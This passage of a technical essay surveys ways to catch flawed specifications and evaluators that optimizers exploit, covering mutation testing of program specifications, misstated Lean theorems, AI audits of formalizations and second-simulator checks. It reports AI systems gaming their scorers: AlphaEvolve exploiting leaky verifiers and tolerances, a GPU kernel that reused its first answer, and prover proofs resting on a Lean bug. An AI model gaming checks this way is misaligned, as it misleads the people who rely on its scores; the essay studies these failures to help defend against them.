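The researchers reached no conclusion about 50 of the survivors. The other 157, more than half, were equivalent mutants, meaning the change didn't affect what the program did. Ji and Xu give a short example in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*. A payment program sets a balance to zero if the amount is greater than or equal to the balance, and otherwise subtracts the amount. Changing "greater than or equal to" to "greater than" has no effect, because subtracting also gives zero when the two are equal.

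Equivalent mutants are a serious problem for a blind check, because somebody has to understand the surrounding code to see that a change is harmless. This takes under two minutes for a short Dafny program, but the programs from an evolutionary search can run to thousands of lines that nobody has understood.

Ji and Xu avoid much of this reading with a tool called FAST, which runs the project's existing tests on mutants that satisfy the specification. If such a mutant fails a test, the change affects behavior that the test's writer cared about. The gap in the specification is then almost certainly a mistake, and nobody has to read the program to find out. If the tests exercise the changed code and still pass, it is more likely that the gap is deliberate or the mutant is equivalent to the original program. If no test reaches the changed code, a person has to decide.

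The researchers first tried FAST on the smart contracts of the Diem Payment Network. It found 404 places to make a change, and 16 mutants survived. Thirteen of these exposed real omissions in the specification, which the developers fixed. In the most serious case, FAST replaced a 1 with a 0, so an account's transaction counter no longer increased. This would have let an attacker resubmit an old payment. The specification allowed the change, but a unit test failed. Test failures identified eight of the 13 omissions, four of them only after the project had extended its test setup. The researchers confirmed the other five by hand.

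Amazon's s2n, which implements the encryption protocol for secure web connections, had 6,772 places where FAST could change the code. FAST used an evolutionary search that favoured mutants with fewer verification errors, so it was an optimizer searching for programs that the specification wrongly accepts. After 72 hours it had 348 survivors. Ji and Xu examined 22 and found that 21 exposed gaps, but they had prioritized mutants that failed tests, so this is weak evidence about the other 326. In one of the 21, the mutated code would always crash when run, but neither the specification nor the tests covered it.

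The referee is useful only to the extent that the tests are independent of the specification. Ji and Xu assume that separate teams write the program, the specification and the tests from the same requirements. If one language model writes all three, the same misunderstanding can easily appear in each, and no mutant would reveal it.

### When the prover fails for another reason

Language models now write specifications too, but passing a verifier is a poor test of a specification because an empty one always passes. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications for Java programs, most of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7 percent had no postcondition.

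Mutation should expose such specifications, and an earlier benchmark, FormalBench, used it for this purpose. It alters the program, runs the verifier again and counts every failure as a detection. But the verifier can fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. Misu and colleagues show this with a program that swaps upper and lower case. An empty specification should detect none of the program's 33 mutants, but it scored 0.09 because the prover could not complete a routine range check in the mutated code. A specification describing every case exactly scored 0.94 and could not have reached 1, because two mutants were equivalent to the original program. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 percent of detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32 percent were timeouts, and the rest were other failures in the mutated code.

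On the same 55 specifications, the score still had a higher correlation with human ratings of completeness (0.72) than the researchers' own measure did (0.45). It can therefore rank specifications, but a single detection may mean nothing, and a writer can't use the score to find which line to fix.

Spec-Harness tests a specification without using the program. It takes an input whose correct output is known, changes the output, and has the prover try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If the prover finds neither proof, the case is undecided and doesn't count. Only 35.6 percent of the verified specifications both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

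Coding agents can use these scores as feedback. In one benchmark, OpenAI's Codex met both thresholds on 60 percent of the tasks without the scores and 75 percent with them, measured on cases it had not seen. Claude Code rose from 52 to 62 percent, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86 to 74 percent, since a stronger specification is harder to prove.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, found the same ambiguity with correct outputs. For each of 164 programming problems, they asked language models to prove that a specification accepted a set of correct answers, 756 on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six models they tried, succeeded on the whole set for 28 percent of the specifications it had written and 30 percent of those that human experts had written and reviewed.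 Since it did little better on the experts' specifications, most of the failures were probably failures to find a proof rather than flaws in the specifications.

Yang and colleagues also tried ten wrong outputs per problem, produced by running mutated programs, and these eliminated no further specifications from any model. They take this as a sign that specifications accepting all the correct answers are usually precise. But the test was lenient, because a specification failed only if the model judged that it accepted a wrong output and then proved that it did. A missing proof therefore counted in the specification's favour, as it does in FormalBench. The result is still some evidence of precision, because the same model had already proved that these specifications accepted hundreds of correct outputs.

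*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on this kind of score. In one example, a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is paired with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and the empty list with 99. A specification that requires only that the answer for a non-empty list be at least as large as every element rejects just the 3, so it scores 0.25. If it also requires the answer to be in the list, it rejects 14 and 100 too and scores 0.75.

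A specification that rejected every output would score 1, so Huang and colleagues count the score only if the specification passes the verifier. When they dropped this condition for a small model, the share of wrong outputs that its specifications rejected rose from 22 to 29 percent, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell below the initial 1.7 percent.

They also point out that the score measures how closely a specification describes the program, not how closely it matches what anyone intended. If the program were an exploit, a perfect score would mean the specification described the exploit exactly.

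### Choosing a tolerance for physics code

The same idea works without a prover. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 50 tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips to simulate fluids, solids and granular materials. Most of the checks compare an agent's output with that of a reference program and accept it if the difference is within a tolerance. The tolerance has to be loose enough to allow for the small differences between correct programs, which come from rounding and from adding numbers in different orders, but tight enough to catch real errors.

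To choose the tolerances, Sun and colleagues compared correct variants, which should pass, with deliberately faulty ones, which should fail, such as variants with a missing term or a flipped sign. They report that the differences were well below the tolerances for the correct variants and far above them for the faulty ones, so moderately different tolerances would not have changed any outcome. In effect, the correct variants test the false-alarm rate and the faulty ones test the detection rate before any agent submits a solution.

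The check's sensitivity also depends on which quantity it compares. Suppose a particle at position 1,000 should move forward by 0.01, but a flipped sign moves it back by 0.01. The error is 0.002 percent of the particle's position but 200 percent of its intended movement. The benchmark compares movements, so large coordinates can't hide a mistake in the update.

These trials cover mistakes in carrying out a prescribed method. If the reference program modelled the physics wrongly, a faithful copy would pass. A program could also produce accurate output while doing some of its work outside the timed section, and the benchmark relies on separate code checks and an AI auditor to catch that.

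### Exploits far from any mutant

Mutants are copies of an existing solution with small, familiar errors added. An exploit can be nothing like that solution, so it isn't obvious that a specification that kills mutants is much more likely to catch exploits.

For missing requirements, the distance often doesn't matter. The incomplete sorting rule permits a list with one number missing, a list of unrelated numbers and an empty list. The same omission permits all three, so a mutant only has to reach the nearest one to expose it. The solar-cell team could have started from a sound two-tier design and deleted the panel connecting the tiers. The original simulator allowed floating tiers, so the design would probably have kept most of its score, and the team would have learned about the missing rule before running the search.

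Other flaws appear only in designs far from ordinary ones. Moving the corner of a normal panel by a few centimetres would never produce the slivers that let light through. Similarly, one small edit would not turn a legitimate GPU kernel into the kernel in Luo and colleagues' work that stored its first answer and kept returning it.

Mutation testers have traditionally relied on the "coupling effect", the observation that tests which catch simple errors also catch most complicated ones. Ji and Xu found mixed evidence for it. They found nothing new by trying every pair of changes in Diem's code, but nine of the 348 surviving mutants in s2n combined changes in several places. One of these disabled a validity check with two edits, although the verifier caught each edit on its own. Their search also favoured mutants with fewer changes, so it was not a strong test of mutants far from the original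 code. Moreover, the coupling effect is about programmers' mistakes, which tend to be close to correct programs because programmers are trying to write correct ones. Rewarding an optimizer only for its score gives it no incentive to stay close to a correct program, so the share of mutants a specification kills is a poor estimate of the share of exploits it would catch.

Mutating a solution is informative only if the original was sound, and people often turn to an optimizer because they don't have a good solution. An older, weaker solution is enough, such as the open cube from 2012. Without one, the only solution left to mutate is the optimizer's own output, which may already exploit a flaw in the specification.

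Tightening the specification can work even then. In the trials with planted bugs, Goldweber and colleagues tested the faulty sorting rule with both a correct and an incorrect program. With the correct program, none of the 50 mutated rules survived, so the method missed the bug. They attribute this to extra conditions in that program's proof. With the incorrect program, a mutant survived and revealed the bug. The programs were very small, though, and the method still needs a complete proof that the solution meets the original specification.

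Some checks, such as spec-testing proofs, need only examples. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary test cases in the same way. This works because Dafny checks a test's assertions against the specification alone and ignores the program's code. One of the paper's tests looks for the number 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6] and accepts either position where it occurs. A tool that made wrong outputs by altering one program's answer might label the other position as wrong, and would then penalize a specification for correctly allowing both. In a design problem like the solar roof, where thousands of shapes are acceptable, a person would have to say which of the altered designs were bad.

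## Machine-checked proofs of misstated theorems

In formal mathematics, the specification is a statement written in a kind of programming language, and the solution is a proof that a computer checks step by step. Nobody has to follow the proof to trust the result, even if an AI model wrote thousands of lines of it, as long as the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal problem is called a misformalization, and a flawless proof of it can establish something nobody asked about. Because the computer-checked proof is almost certainly correct, formal mathematics is the clearest place to see how well a wrong specification can be detected without understanding the solution.

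### What the kernel certifies

Most of this work uses Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, together with its shared library, Mathlib. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a few standard axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces a problem through five stages. Someone poses it in ordinary language, someone translates it into Lean, a prover writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and other software reports the result. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the Lean statement. The translation may still be unfaithful, the original problem may be false or ambiguous, and the surrounding software may wrongly report success.

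That last failure has occurred in Lean versions before 4.20.0. Because of a bug in a command that searches for useful lemmas, Lean in rare circumstances reported no error even though the theorem had never reached the kernel. At least three of the proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and separate tools such as SafeVerify now compare each submitted theorem with the original, reject added axioms and run the proof through the kernel again. With these precautions, most of the remaining risk is that the theorem is misstated.

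Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need extra care. If the task is to find the smallest number with some property, a solver could give "the smallest number with that property" as its answer, and Lean would accept a proof that this is correct. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Conjectures* that Lean can't check whether an answer is meaningful, so a person or an AI model has to.

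A misstated theorem can be too easy to prove or impossible to prove. Trying to prove an impossible one mostly wastes effort. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 benchmark problems with certified flaws, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But for an open conjecture, a disproof also counts as a solution. If the formal version is false by accident, a prover can refute it, and someone may announce that the original conjecture is false.

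### A theorem with impossible hypotheses

A problem proposed for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite periodic word W, made of the letters a and b, whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that at least n nonempty words are ubiquitous. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained a Lean statement of the problem that reads as follows in ordinary notation.

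Let W assign a letter to every integer, let n be a positive integer and let N be a natural number. Suppose that

- 2ⁿ < N,
- W(z + N) = W(z) for every integer z, and
- for every natural number N′ < N, it is false that W(z + N′) = W(z) for every integer z.

Then there are n different nonempty words that are ubiquitous in W.

The third condition should make N the smallest period. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and this allows a short proof:

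1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is at least 3.
2. The third condition therefore applies to N′ = 0, and it is false that W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z.
3. But z + 0 is z, so W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the theorem.

The kernel correctly accepts this proof, although the proof is unrelated to ubiquitous words. The original statement lacked the condition 0 < N′ < N, which has since been added to the benchmark.

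Anyone who reads those four steps can see the trick. The equivalent of Certora's "assert false" check, which tries to derive "false" from the hypotheses, would find it too. Trying to disprove the theorem would not reveal the flaw, because a disproof needs a word that meets all three conditions but has too few ubiquitous words, and no word meets all three.

### Searching for counterexamples and contradictions

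Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated this check and 11 others. Their counterexample checker tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. One benchmark problem asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the expression t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. At t = 2 the expression therefore becomes 0 + 180 instead of 160, so trying that value refutes the theorem.

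Lean can check such a refutation, or a proof of "false" from the hypotheses, so either one is conclusive. A failed search for either is much weaker evidence that the theorem is free of these flaws, because the only counterexample may be a large number, or the contradiction may take a long argument to reach.

Most of the other checkers look for risky expressions. Lean gives many operations a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined, so 2/0 is 0 and the square root of a negative number is 0. When a checker finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and warns if it can't prove this, though the statement may still be correct. The researchers labelled 55 such warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

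Running the checkers on five widely used benchmarks and their variants produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable, vacuous or otherwise unsound.

Dividing 398 by the 10,318 statements checked would give a misleading error rate, because the same problems appear many times in the total. Other groups have copied, translated and partly corrected these benchmarks, and the audit counts each version separately. miniF2F has 488 problems, but its seven versions contribute 3,166 statements. Two of those versions contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test sets, so all 74 findings in one appear again in the other. An error is counted once for every copy that retains it, and corrected copies still add to the number of statements.

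The certificates are also unevenly spread, with 208 of the 398 coming from the benchmark ProverBench. ProverBench also has 199 findings of another kind, in which a problem file assumes a fact as an axiom, so any solver can cite it without proof. About half of the certified problems therefore probably contain an assumed axiom rather than a false or vacuous theorem.

### Comparing a statement with its source

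To solve one problem from the 1983 Olympiad, you must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Some versions of miniF2F leave out the second part. The remaining statement is true and its hypotheses are consistent, so searching for counterexamples or contradictions won't reveal the omission. Someone has to compare the statement with the original problem to find it.

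AI models can flag misstated theorems before any proof exists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems, each with its informal text and Lean statement, and asked about six types of error separately, for a total of 552 judgments. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, found 91 percent of the errors (a recall of 0.91), but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct (a precision of 0.24).

Together with the model's overall accuracy of 54.6 percent, these figures imply that about 84 of the 552 cases were real errors and that the false-alarm rate was about 52 percent. The model flagged well over half of all cases. The absence of a flag was more informative than a flag, since errors made up about 15 percent of all cases but only about 3 percent of those the model didn't flag. The researchers built the set largely from known errors, so neither percentage applies to an ordinary benchmark.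 The model was also much worse at finding mistranslations, including contradictory premises, than at noticing missing conditions or wrong definitions. Automatic searches can find some of those contradictions, so there is good reason to use both methods.

Newer models have found errors that specialists missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months formalizing the main results of 50 papers by hand. After mathematicians with Lean experience had reviewed every statement, the team ran three AI audits, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The team asked the models to look for subtle errors, encouraged them to test special cases, and told them that an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof would be a welcome sign of a misformalization.

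The audits found no significant problem for 32 of the papers. For 11, they found mistakes in the translation, which the team confirmed and fixed before releasing the dataset. For the other seven, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper bounds a positive quantity by an expression containing the logarithm of a number ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero and so the bound fails.

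So 22 percent of these statements still contained a translation error after careful human review. This is a strong argument for AI audits, but it doesn't give their detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors all three missed. By early October 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, and nobody had reported another misformalization. These proofs are reassuring mainly if someone checked how they worked.

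### Where the errors come from

The Formal Conjectures repository, run by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Mathematicians contribute statements, and any AI system can try to prove them. A statement in a shared collection usually exists before its solution, so nobody can have shaped it to fit a proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, it used the repository's existing statement with only technical changes.

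The repository's maintainers have also classified 291 misformalizations that they fixed:

| Type | Origin | Repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Translation | 9 | Misplaced brackets put a condition inside a limit |
| Semantic | Translation | 103 | A rule meant for positive numbers also covered zero |
| Misrepresentation | Translation | 140 | The translator left out a hypothesis |
| Implicit convention | Incomplete source | 23 | The source meant "for all sufficiently large N" but didn't state it |
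| Reporting | Incorrect source | 15 | A 1969 paper dropped "at most" from a condition published in 1968 |
| Mathematical | Incorrect source | 1 | An Erdős problem lacked an upper bound and was trivial as written |

Translation caused 252 of the 291 errors, or 87 percent. In the other 39, the informal text was incomplete or wrong, so a literal translation would have reproduced the problem. To find those errors, a reviewer has to know what the mathematicians intended as well as what they wrote.

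Browning and colleagues report a much higher figure of 511 merged fixes to the same repository as of 2 October 2026. The two papers probably count different things. Firsching and colleagues sorted errors by type, whereas Browning and colleagues counted changes to the repository, and one statement can need several changes. Problem 128 on a list of Paul Erdős's questions took at least four. The 291 may also come from an earlier count. Neither figure is an error rate, because the number of repairs depends on how hard people look for errors.

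An audit of a fixed sample is more useful for that purpose. Firsching and colleagues re-examined 100 statements drawn at random from those not marked as open problems, and found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, and so could have let a prover succeed at something easier. At most two of those had a trivial proof.

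The maintainers describe 14 percent as a lower bound. The error rate may be considerably higher for research problems, because 43 of the 100 statements were simple supporting facts, nearly all of which already have proofs in the repository. If all 14 errors were among the 50 solved research problems in the sample, the error rate for those problems would be 28 percent.

### Test lemmas

Many of those supporting facts are test lemmas, which are small theorems that ought to hold if a definition is right. One definition in the repository was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and that coefficient is 0 for powers that don't appear. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. A test lemma asserting that x + 1 has only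 odd coefficients would have exposed the error, because the lemma would have been impossible to prove.

Writing a test lemma requires knowing what the definition should mean, but not how to prove the main theorem. The repository has 2,144 test lemmas, and 98 percent have proofs.

An AI system can be made to prove that a formal definition gives known values before it starts on the real problem. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with feedback from Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used it on 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which a language model had translated into Lean. For each question, the system first had to prove that the Lean definition produced the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. This catches a definition that starts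 the sequence in the wrong place or rounds the wrong way, if the error affects those terms.

It doesn't test the conjecture, so the translation could define the sequence perfectly and still misstate the encyclopedia's conjecture about it. After the system had found its proofs, people reviewed the statements and confirmed that 44 were correctly translated and previously unproved.

### When a proof exposes the statement

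DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the Formal Conjectures repository, trying to prove and disprove the statements. Firsching and colleagues report that the people who inspect the results mainly find misformalizations. A short solution to a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades is a reason to reread the statement.

Disproofs can be especially useful for finding misstated theorems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple program that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. On 236 problems selected as open, the program settled eight and also produced several short disproofs of statements that turned out to be flawed. One of these statements was a flawed version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was open at the time. The conjecture says that every four-dimensional space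 that loosely resembles a sphere (is "homotopy equivalent" to it) is the ordinary sphere, even for the purposes of calculus.

The Lean version omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two different points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Geometers have little reason to state this condition separately because they normally include it in the definition of a manifold, the kind of space the conjecture is about. In Lean it is a separate assumption. Without it, the statement also covered non-Hausdorff spaces that are homotopy equivalent to the sphere but have a different overall shape. These spaces are counterexamples to the Lean statement but not to the conjecture. A separate correction to the repository added the condition and a Lean proof that the old statement was false.

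In two other Erdős problems, the original wording was itself ambiguous. Problem 125 asks whether the sums a + b have positive density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The "natural density" of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that are in the set. This limit doesn't exist if the share keeps fluctuating without settling. Lower and upper density always exist, because they are the lowest and highest levels to which the share keeps returning.

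The repository stated problem 125 and part (i) of problem 741 in terms of natural density, and AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for both. Under that reading, a solver can show that a set doesn't have positive density by showing that its share of the integers up to n doesn't converge as n grows, even if the share always stays well above zero. After the proofs appeared, the wording changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in problem 741(i). The system then solved the corrected versions too, proving for problem 125 that the lower density is zero.

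In this case a person may have to ask whoever posed the problem. AlphaProof Nexus also solved a real-valued version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green. Green then explained that the intended problem allowed complex values. A numerical search produced a candidate counterexample to the complex version, and the system proved that it worked.

The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the repository's statement of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. Accounts differ on whether the proof depended on an error in the statement. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the proof exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the misformalization until this trivial proof appeared. Firsching and colleagues write that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof didn't use it.

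Although an extra hypothesis weakens a theorem, this one can't be what made the problem easy, because the proof never uses it. Deleting it leaves a valid proof of the stronger theorem. The two accounts can both be right if they describe different flaws. One is the harmless extra hypothesis in the Lean statement. The other is a difference between the problem as written, with or without that hypothesis, and the harder problem that Erdős had in mind. On this reading, Aristotle solved the problem as written but shouldn't be credited with solving the harder one.

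### How people noticed the errors

None of these papers records how people first noticed each repaired error, so the share that the checks found is unknown. In the cases described in detail, the first warning usually came from a machine. AI audits flagged the 11 mistranslations in the Annals dataset after human reviewers had missed them. Proofs drew attention to the ambiguous densities and, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, to the problem with Erdős 124. A short disproof revealed the error in the Poincaré statement. Green's correction is the clearest exception. These examples probably overstate the role of machines, because papers about AI provers are more likely to describe errors that AI provers found, and a reviewer who corrects a statement before it enters the repository may leave no public record.

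People still had to interpret nearly all of the warnings. Even a certified disproof doesn't establish whether the conjecture is false or the translation is wrong. For the Poincaré statement, someone had to know that geometers take the Hausdorff condition for granted. But proof attempts can reduce the number of statements people need to check. AlphaProof Nexus tried 353 Erdős problems and solved nine, and experts checked the statements of those nine against the original conjectures.

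Reading the proof itself is less dependable. The proof about ubiquitous words takes four steps, but the longest proof that Moalla and colleagues' program produced has 7,124 lines, and a contradiction between two hypotheses could be hidden anywhere in it. Software can try to derive "false" from the hypotheses, or delete each hypothesis in turn and check whether the proof still works. Neither test would have settled the meaning of "density" in problem 125, where someone had to ask which kind Erdős meant.

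## Second simulators and higher-fidelity models

Most designs come without a theorem to prove. Engineers and scientists usually score them with a simulator or some other numerical program, and no proof connects those scores to reality. One blind check is to run the winner through another simulator and compare the scores:

1. Optimize in simulator A, and keep simulator B out of the search.
2. Run the winner in B, along with some ordinary designs that nobody optimized.
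3. Use the ordinary designs to measure how far apart the two scores usually are, and choose the largest drop from A to B that you will tolerate.
4. Flag the winner if its score drops by more than that.

The ordinary designs are necessary because two good simulators rarely agree exactly. If B scores everything 5 percent lower than A, a 5 percent drop is no reason for suspicion.

The second simulator, B, can be a finer version of the first, A, with the same equations but smaller time steps, more grid points or more precise arithmetic. This gives B higher fidelity, meaning it more closely reproduces what it models, and it can expose designs that depend on coarse steps or rounding. But B repeats any wrong equation in A, and usually A's programming errors too. A simulator that other people built with different methods can also expose these errors, unless its builders made the same mistakes. It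 takes more work, and when the two simulators' scores disagree, either simulator may be wrong.

### AlphaEvolve's leaky verifiers

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited the programs that scored its answers. One cause was what they call a "leaky verifier", which tests a global condition, such as "this function is positive everywhere", at only a finite set of points.

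Suppose a verifier checks that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, although it falls to −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing would catch it, but cos(400πx) would pass even the finer test. Choosing the test points at random after the search would almost certainly catch both functions. To be certain, the verifier needs a limit L on how steep the function can be. If the test points are h apart, every point is within h/2 of a test point, so a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point guarantees that the function is never negative.

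A problem about triangles in networks shows both an exploit and a repair of this kind. The edge density of a network is the share of possible connections that are present, and its triangle density is the share of possible triangles that are present. The task was to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, a curve made of arches.

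AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's edge density and triangle density as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. The area soon became smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a correct answer. The curve is made of arches, and a straight line between two points on an arch runs below it. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible. For example, a network with edge density 1/2 can have a triangle density of 0, and one with edge density 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. The straight line between these points gives a triangle density of 0.111 at edge density 7/12, but the true minimum there is about 0.119.

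The networks were legitimate, but the evaluator made a false assumption about the densities between them. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this with a limit on the slope. Removing connections can't create triangles, and adding them raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. Each network therefore sets a ceiling on the true curve, formed by a horizontal line to the network's left and a line of slope 3 to its right. The revised evaluator measured the area below all these ceilings. With only the two networks in the example, the ceiling at 7/12 is 0.222, which is much too high, but adding networks lowers it. The new score is never less than the true area, so no choice of networks can beat the real optimum. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

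The researchers noticed this exploit because they knew the answer. On an open problem, a conservative evaluator can serve as simulator B. The team also searched for the largest three-dimensional "sofa" that can get through a corridor with two turns. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84, and a more careful calculation gave a guaranteed lower bound of 1.81. The two earlier candidates had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77, so the new shape was still larger under the stricter evaluation.

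Other problems in the same paper needed different second looks:

| Problem | Evaluator during the search | Closer check or repair |
|---|---|---|
| An inequality about overlapping functions | Numerical integration, which very irregular functions exploited to get impossible scores | The team would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes |
| An uncertainty principle | Fast but leaky floating-point arithmetic | Slower arithmetic with exact fractions |
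| Overlapping triangles with the smallest total area | A standard geometry library | A separate calculation of the area from random or closely spaced points |
| Polynomials of nearly constant size on a circle | Values at sampled points | More sample points after the search |
| Tiling an n × n grid | Only perfect-square values of n | A run on every n, where the results were inconsistent |

The tiling program is a good example of a check that doesn't require understanding the solution. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every grid size, but the scores covered only sizes such as 16, 25 and 36. One program was optimal at every perfect square but unreliable elsewhere. Anyone could see this from a chart of its scores, even though the researchers write that some successful programs worked without identifying the mathematical principle behind the solution.

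An optimizer can also exploit a verifier's numerical tolerance. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, describes one case in the 2025 blog post *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others, but the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal, which rewarded degenerate polygons with several corners in almost the same place. In the version Georgiev and colleagues describe, the evaluator divides the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together no longer helps.

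Exact evaluation, where possible, removes the tolerance. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) uses language models to look for formulas that approximate derivatives while preserving certain identities from calculus. A model proposes only the structure of a formula, a conventional program solves for the coefficients, and a separate verifier tests them. For selected results, the system reconstructs the coefficients as exact fractions, so the identities hold exactly. This rules out exploits of rounding, but people still have to choose the right identities.

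### Why the winning score is too high

Even a simulator with no systematic error overrates the winning design on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Suppose three designs are equally good, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The design with the highest score has the most favorable error, so its score is too high by 0.85 on average. With 500 equally good designs, the average excess is about 3. An unbiased second simulator would therefore give the winner a lower score on average, even though the design doesn't exploit any flaw in the first.

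Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in robot training. They train a controller on many versions of a simulator, with different masses, friction coefficients and so on. Let J(θ) be the average score of controller θ over all possible versions, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n versions in the training sample. They define the simulation optimization bias as

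E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all controllers and E is the average over possible samples.

The bias can't be negative. Let θ* be the controller with the highest true average. In any sample, the winner scores at least as well as θ*, because θ* was also a candidate. The average score of θ* over many samples is J(θ*), so the winner's average score is at least J(θ*). The expected bias never increases as the sample grows.

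Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require running every possible version of the simulator. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far a candidate controller falls short of the best one. They sample some versions, find the controller that does best on them, and measure how much better it does than the candidate. They use this gap to decide when to stop training. In tests on two balancing machines, controllers trained this way worked on the real hardware without further training.

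However, all the versions come from one simulator, so varying the friction coefficient can show that a controller depends on a particular value, but not that the friction equation is wrong.

### When two simulators make the same mistake

Re-evaluating the winning design in a second simulator works best if the two simulators' errors are unrelated. But simulators often share equations, measurements or software libraries, so a design that scores too high in the first is likely to score too high in the second as well.

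Suppose simulators A and B both have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and A overrates the winner by 3. B is then expected to overrate it by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the expected drop in score from A to B is only 0.6. The actual drop varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A drop of zero would therefore be only one standard deviation below the expected drop, even though A's score is too high by 3.

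To use this as a check, we need a threshold. For a design that A scores correctly, the expected drop is zero, again with a standard deviation of 0.6. Setting the threshold at two standard deviations, or 1.2, gives a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent but only a 16 percent chance of flagging the overrated winner. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, with the same false-alarm rate.

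| Correlation of errors | Expected drop | Standard deviation of drop | Chance of flagging the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 6% |

Averaging the two scores doesn't help much either. With a correlation of 0.8, the average still overrates the winner by 2.7.

This model suits errors that come from many small approximations better than it suits an exploit that depends on a single bug. Two sunlight simulators might agree closely on every ordinary roof, but if only one lets light through very thin panels, a roof made of such panels will score far lower in the other. Conversely, two simulators may have mostly unrelated errors and still share one bug that a search finds. The correlation on ordinary designs is therefore a poor guide to whether B will catch a particular exploit. Checking what the simulators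 have in common, including their code, data and developers, is more useful.

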